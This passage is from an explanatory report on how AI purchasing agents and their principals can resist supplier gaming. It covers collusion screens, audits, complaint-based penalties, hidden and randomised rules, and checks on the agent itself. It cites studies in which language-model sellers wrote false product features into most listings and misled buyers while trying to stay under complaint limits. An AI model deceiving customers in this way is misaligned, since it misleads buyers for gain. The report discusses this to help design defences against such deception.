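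Suppose the agent uses the close-bids test, under which a competing firm should lose narrowly in at most 10% of its auctions. It flags a supplier if the share is more than α above this limit. By Ortner and colleagues' formula, the chance of wrongly flagging a competing firm after *M* auctions is at most

exp(−α²*M* / 2).

To keep this below 5% while flagging suppliers with narrow losses in more than 20% of auctions, the agent needs about 600 auctions. At one order a week, that takes more than 11 years. If the agent raises the threshold to 40%, it needs only about 67 auctions, but it will catch only blatant bunching.

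Some cartels cannot be detected from one buyer's records. If suppliers divide up the customers, each customer sees the same firm make the best offer every time, as it would if that firm were simply loyal and efficient. The pattern appears only when someone compares several customers' records. A company that runs agents for thousands of buyers could make that comparison, if competition law and its customers allow it to pool the bids.

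Records that show only who won are a weak substitute for full bids when screening for collusion. Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo (2026), in *Cheap Signals, Costly Proof*, find that a screen based on such records can look more accurate than it is when researchers check it against a list of firms with contacts to a cartel. This can happen if the screen's score rises with how often a firm takes part in auctions. The error depends on how unevenly firms participate.

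A regulator can follow up a suspicious pattern by getting a warrant or offering leniency to the first firm that confesses. The agent can ask a supplier to explain its prices, but it can't search the supplier's email. The principal could sue, but since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, American courts have required more than suspicious parallel behaviour. Ortner and colleagues argue that failing a safe test is strong enough evidence to meet this standard, because competition can't explain the failure.

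The agent can punish a cartel only by no longer buying from it, which is a weak threat if every supplier belongs to the cartel or those outside it charge more. In the first example, the agent paid €96 for a box that should have cost €80. If the only supplier outside the cartel charges €98, switching costs the principal another €2 a box. The cartel would lose one customer, while a regulator could fine it as much as it had earned from all its customers.

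## Which safeguards keep the agent's choices in its principal's interest?

A single buyer can check whether a supplier's claims are true, even though it can't investigate a cartel as a regulator can. Most models of strategic classification leave out these checks and let the buyer choose only its scoring rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits, so the buyer also chooses how often to check each feature and how much a supplier loses when a check exposes a fake.

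### How much checking is enough?

Faking a feature stops paying when

*p*Δ ≥ *D*,

where *p* is the chance that a check exposes the fake, Δ is what a caught supplier loses, and *D* is what the supplier saves by faking instead of doing the honest work. The loss Δ includes the contract the supplier would have won as well as any penalty.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan applicant falls just short of approval. Approval is worth 1 and being caught faking is worth −1, so a caught faker loses 2. Earning a credential reduces the applicant's payoff by 0.6, inflating income by 0.3 and overstating assets by 0.2. The table adds the expected loss from detection to these amounts.

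| | No audits | 5% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At a 5% detection rate the applicant overstates their assets, and at 40% they earn the credential. By the formula, the lender needs a rate of only 15% for income and 20% for assets. But the lender has to check both, because an applicant who faces 20% detection on assets and only 5% on income will inflate their income.

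Audits lead to better work only if the cost of honest work is low enough. If the credential cost more than 1, the applicant would never earn it. Stopping the false asset claim would then require a 40% detection rate, and the applicant would give up instead of improving.

The required detection rate also depends on how much a supplier loses if caught. A firm with a reputation to protect may lose 2, while a shell company that can reopen under another name loses only the contract, worth 1. Stopping the shell company from overstating its assets therefore takes a 40% detection rate, compared with 20% for the firm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a buyer with one audit rate for everyone may do best to let some suppliers of this kind keep cheating, because deterring the last of them costs more than it saves.

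Audits can keep a feature usable when raising the passing score no longer works. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 100, new software halved the cost of faking a point, and the buyer needed an impossible passing score of 110. With audits, the buyer can return to 70, which good suppliers reach without faking anything. A supplier with a true score of 69 would gain 19.5 by faking the last point. If a caught supplier loses the contract, worth 20, and pays a penalty of 80, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. The penalty could come from a warrant.

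These figures are based on the assumption that large and small fakes are equally easy to spot. If small ones are harder to spot, a supplier can lower its risk of detection by spreading a large fake over several features. Suppose a full-size fake on one feature has a 40% risk of detection and a half-size fake has a 10% risk. Two half-size fakes together have a 19% risk. If faking costs 0.2 either way and a caught supplier loses 2, spreading the fake cuts its total cost from 1.0 to 0.58, just below the 0.6 for honest work.

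To stop a bad sale, the buyer also has to inspect the item before confirming the purchase. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace run by language models and counts how many bad sales an ideal inspection would have stopped. The missing or overstated items that still got through all came from shipped orders, not in-person meetings. An agent that buys online could get some of the same protection by withholding payment until someone has examined the delivery.

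Suppliers can also prepare for a check if they know what it contains. *LLM eBay* (2026) describes a market for customised language models in which the platform tests each seller's model with hidden questions. If all the questions leak, the tests are worth no more than the sellers' own unverified claims. Writing fresh questions costs more as the number of sellers grows. The market's guarantee also doesn't cover sellers who tune their models to pass the test.

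### When more auditing does harm

Auditors make mistakes, so extra audits eventually hurt honest suppliers more than cheats. Suppose half of all suppliers are good and half are bad. A contract is worth 1, faking costs a bad supplier 0.2, and any supplier an audit flags loses 10. Audits wrongly flag good suppliers a fifth as often as they catch fakes. Faking is then no longer profitable once audits catch 8% of fakes, and good suppliers stop applying once audits catch more than 50%. In the table, a right decision means accepting a good supplier or turning away a bad one.

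| Detection rate | What suppliers do | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Bad suppliers fake | 50 |
| 4% | Bad suppliers fake | 52 |
| 8% | Bad suppliers give up | 99 |
| 40% | Bad suppliers give up | 96 |
| Above 50% | Good suppliers leave too | 50 |

Auditing beyond 8% only adds false alarms, because there is no faking left to deter. The table also leaves out the cost of the audits, which the buyer has to pay.

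A buyer can deter faking with frequent checks and a mild penalty, or with rare checks and a harsh one. To offset a gain of 0.4 from faking, it can combine 40% detection with a loss of 1, 20% with a loss of 2, or 4% with a loss of 10. Rare checks with a harsh penalty are the cheapest for the buyer. But the same penalty falls on honest suppliers that an audit wrongly flags, and a loss of 10 may bankrupt a workshop that could survive a loss of 1. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm will choose the harshest penalty allowed and as few checks as possible. Someone who also counted the harm to honest suppliers would check more often and punish less. A principal has a selfish reason to do the same if harsh penalties scare off good bidders.

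The buyer should announce how often it audits but not which orders it will check. Suppliers react to the rate they expect, so a supplier that expects 10% detection when the true rate is 20% may still cheat. The buyer also has to keep auditing at the announced rate. Once fakes disappear, audits look like a waste of money, but faking will become profitable again if the buyer cuts back on audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti avoid this problem by assuming that the buyer commits to a rate and deals with each supplier once.

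A buyer rarely knows how much suppliers gain from faking, so it has to find a good audit rate by trial and error. With a single feature to check, the loss from this trial and error grows roughly with √*T* over *T* orders if suppliers' gains are spread smoothly, but it can grow with *T*<sup>2/3</sup> if the gains cluster at particular levels. For 1,000 orders, these losses are about 32 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

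### Penalties when nobody sees the truth

Some claims are too expensive to check, or only the seller knows whether they are true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether complaints could replace audits. In their simulated marketplace, language models wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. The researchers knew each product's true features, but the platform saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied customers who complained by mistake.

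Telling the sellers to be honest did not work. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added to listings were false. Four AI models acting as buyers also chose between an honest listing and one with false features for the same product. Even the model that chose the false listing least often did so 80% of the time when it contained a single false feature, and more often when it contained several.

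In each round, the platform lowers a seller's reputation by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the seller's complaint rate, *r* is its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. Complaints below the level τ cost nothing, which protects honest sellers from mistaken ones. The term λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because customers scrutinise them less and complain less often when misled. With the values in the study, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. The researchers based λ on an assumption about how trust reduces complaints and did not measure the effect.

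They compared this penalty with five others in markets of 30 sellers, using four models. It gave the best combined result for consumers and honest sellers with every model. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty and 89% to 96% of them under the others.

On its own, the penalty barely changed how much sellers lied. They lied less only when the software also added a note to a seller's instructions after its score dropped, telling it to reconsider whatever might have caused the loss. A version of the note that stayed in place reduced false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the sellers in the comparison of penalties received notes, but a buyer can't insert them into its suppliers' software. Without the notes, the penalty protects buyers mainly by steering sales away from sellers with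 low ratings.

A seller can also limit its lies to keep its complaint rate within what the platform forgives. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake and the platform forgives a complaint rate of up to 7.5%. If 60% of misled customers complain, the seller can mislead about 4.5% of its customers without a penalty. If only 10% of misled customers complain, it can mislead half of its customers, and if fewer than 7.5% do, it can mislead all of them.

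When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the forgiven range, the models lied too much and lost their reputations, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. The researchers worked out that a perfectly calculating seller would have misled only 2.3%.

The method needs many customers. A manufacturer that places 50 orders a year would see two or three bad deliveries at a rate of 5% and about four at 7.5%, too small a difference to act on. The platform also uses its cleanest sellers to estimate the normal level of mistaken complaints, so it will forgive too much if most sellers lie. A penalty that relies on complaints also gives sellers a reason to file false ones against their rivals, a risk the study did not test.

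### Should suppliers know the rule?

A hidden scoring rule is harder to game, but it can also make good suppliers fail. Under the strict bar of 90, a good supplier with a true score of 75 can pass by spending 15 on a contract worth 20. If the supplier can't see the bar and guesses 85, it spends 10 and fails. If it guesses 96, it expects passing to cost more than the contract is worth, so it spends nothing and also fails.

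Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the accuracy lost by hiding a decision rule the price of opacity. They estimated it with 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper and a rule designed to withstand gaming. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower than with a published rule when each simulated applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and still about four points lower when each had seen 4,096. With few observations, the hidden rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. Applicants with few contacts to learn from suffered most, and small workshops might be in the same position.

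Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy improved accuracy. If the bar is 70, for example, good suppliers pass without doing anything, so hiding the bar mostly confuses suppliers that need to fake their scores. Secrecy reduces accuracy when the hidden bar is so high that even good suppliers must inflate their scores to reach it.

Publishing has a drawback too, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Revealing how the app made its guesses reduced the performance of ordinary models by an average of 23%, but by only about 8% for models that allowed for how easily people could change each habit. The researchers had measured this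 beforehand by paying people to change their habits, and found that outgoing texts were easier to change than incoming calls.

Both results suggest that the choice of rule should depend on whether suppliers can see it. A strict rule works best when they can, while an ordinary rule loses much of its accuracy. Neither study gave people a way to improve, so both leave out the main benefit of publishing a rule, which is that suppliers can improve to meet it. Acea saw this benefit when its suppliers prepared for the new formula.

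Secrecy can also cause more mistakes when the buyer keeps changing its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies candidates who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9.

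A buyer could publish the standards that suppliers can meet only by doing good work, such as a defect rate that the buyer measures itself. It could keep secret the details that would mainly help suppliers fake good work, such as which deliveries it will test.

### Rules drawn at random

A buyer can also discourage faking by revealing only part of its rule. Suppose a contract is worth 20 to a supplier, which can fake the result of either a strength test or a corrosion test for 12. If the supplier knows which test the buyer will use, it can fake that one and gain 8. If it knows only that the buyer will use one of the two, with equal probability, faking loses money on average. Faking both tests costs 24, and faking one costs 12 for a half chance of winning 20, which is worth only 10. A good supplier passes both tests without faking.

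*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies buyers that publish a list of possible rules and privately choose one. It assumes that candidates fake only when they can satisfy every rule on the list. On artificial data designed to show the effect, accuracy was 88.4% with one published rule, 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. In another experiment on artificial data, the burden on qualified candidates first fell as the list grew and then rose moderately, so a longer list isn't always better.

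The buyer's real choice stays the same in this scheme, so suppliers that compare their results can work it out. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, avoid this by drawing a new rule at random for each decision, so suppliers know the odds but not which rule will be drawn. Geary and Gouk prove that the best random mix of rules is never worse than the best fixed rule and is sometimes better. In two artificial examples, randomising cut the share of wrong decisions from 61% to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, and from 43% to 34%. Hiding a fixed rule could do better than randomising when the candidates being classified learned alone, but it lost this advantage once they pooled a few observations.

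On three real datasets with simulated faking, the random mixes helped only when faking was neither very cheap nor very expensive. The example with two tests shows why. If faking a test costs less than 10, a supplier can afford to fake both, and if it costs more than 20, one published test is enough. Randomising may also give two identical suppliers different results, which a public buyer might find hard to defend.

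### What the principal can check

The safeguards described so far act on suppliers, but a principal can also check the agent. Most of the evidence for the following checks comes from simulations, theory and studies of people, rather than from AI agents that buy from suppliers who adapt.

A principal can judge its agent on results that the agent doesn't use to choose suppliers, like the blackouts that Acea's ratings left out. The bracket buyer could record how many brackets crack within a year and keep these figures out of the agent's log.

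In theory, such a measure should stay informative as long as it doesn't affect who gets the orders. If the principal adds the crack data to the agent's log, suppliers have a reason to game that measure too. The same thing happens more slowly if the principal keeps replacing or adjusting the agent until the figures improve. The main drawback is delay, since the principal has to wait a year to learn about problems.

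The principal can also have the agent place some orders at random. For example, the bracket buyer could place 100 of every 1,000 orders at random among all twenty suppliers. The results show what the agent would get without its selection rule, so the difference between them and the results of its normal orders measures what the rule is worth.

| | Good deliveries, chosen suppliers | Good deliveries, random suppliers |
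|---|---|---|
| Fast replies still mean something | 90% | 75% |
| All suppliers have automated | 75% | 75% |

While the rule works, placing some orders at random loses the principal about 15 good deliveries per 1,000 orders. Once every supplier has automated its replies, the random orders no longer reduce good deliveries, and their results show that the rule has become useless. With 100 random orders, a 15-point gap between their rate of good deliveries and the rule's is more than three times what chance would typically produce. Random orders also give a good workshop that answers slowly a chance to prove itself. But a firm that buys once a week would place only about five of them a year, so this check suits a large buyer or an agent that serves many principals.

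There is some theoretical support for adding randomness to the agent's choices. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that occasionally accepts everyone. Candidates then have no reason to fake, so the learner sees their true features. With 20 possible rules and 1,000 rounds, the method accepts everyone in about 5% of rounds, and its regret grows no faster than it would if nobody gamed the rule. A buyer with a single order can't accept everyone, but it could announce a lottery in which features don't count. Randomness doesn't help in every case, because when one of the possible rules makes no mistakes, randomized methods can't beat the known limit for non-random ones over a long enough period.

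Hutton and colleagues' method also depends on telling candidates which rule it has drawn before they respond. They cite earlier work showing that a learner that hides the draw may never perform as well as the best fixed rule. Geary and Gouk's method, by contrast, works only if the draw stays hidden. A buyer may therefore have to reveal its draws while it is still learning, and hide them only once it knows which rules are good.

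Finally, the principal can limit how fast the agent's trust in one supplier grows. In the earlier example, a supplier made €40 on an honest order and €100 on a dishonest one, and its future business was worth €360. Cheating on an order *k* times the usual size earns an extra €60*k*, so the supplier stays honest as long as

60*k* ≤ 360,

which means the agent can safely place orders of up to six times the usual size. If further orders are much less likely, even a normal order may be too large, and the agent needs some other protection, such as an audit or a warrant.

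The argument for this limit comes from the theory of repeated dealings, and the agent may lose bulk discounts by following it. The nearest experimental support is Yang and colleagues' penalty, which is harsher for trusted sellers because customers check them less. By the same logic, an agent shouldn't stop inspecting deliveries from a supplier just because the last hundred were good.

### The safeguards compared

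The table includes four safeguards from earlier sections: warrants, learning with low swap regret, paying the second-best price, and screens for collusion.

| Safeguard | Gaming it stops | What it assumes | Cost | How a supplier might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced audits | False claims about features or deliveries | Checks can expose fakes, and a caught supplier has something to lose | Inspections and false alarms | Fake unchecked features, spread small fakes or change its name |
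| Warrants | False claims | Someone can settle whether a claim was true | Honest sellers tie up cash | Sell without a warrant to buyers who don't insist on one |
| Penalties based on complaints | False claims that nobody can check | Misled customers complain more than satisfied ones, and many sellers are nearly honest | Some lying goes unpunished | Stay just below the limit or file false complaints about rivals |
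| Secret rule | Faking aimed at a particular feature | Suppliers don't compare results | Good suppliers guess wrong and don't know what to improve | Pool results, copy winners or test the public model |
| Published strict rule | Faking by suppliers that can't afford to reach the bar | The buyer knows what faking costs | Good suppliers must spend money to pass | Find a cheaper way to fake |
| Rule drawn at random | Preparing for one known test | Faking is neither very cheap nor very expensive | Identical suppliers get different results | Fake every test once that becomes affordable |
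| Results kept out of selection | Gaming that improves scores but not results | The results reflect what the principal wants | Long delays | Find out which results count and protect only those |
| Random orders | Features that no longer predict quality, and the exclusion of good suppliers | Suppliers can't recognise a random order | Some worse purchases | Register under several names or take extra care with trial orders |
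| Limits on order size | Good behaviour on small orders followed by cheating on a large one | The relationship is likely to continue | Lost bulk discounts | Cheat slightly on every order |
| Learning with low swap regret | Changing terms over time to exploit the agent | No tight budget | Slower learning | Offer a fixed deal that is barely good enough |
| Paying the second-best price | Holding back value | Suppliers don't coordinate, and quality stays the same | The best supplier keeps its advantage over the runner-up | Pay the runner-up to make a low claim |
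| Collusion screens | Coordinated bids | The agent sees many bids, including losing ones | Data collection and false alarms | Change bids to pass the test |
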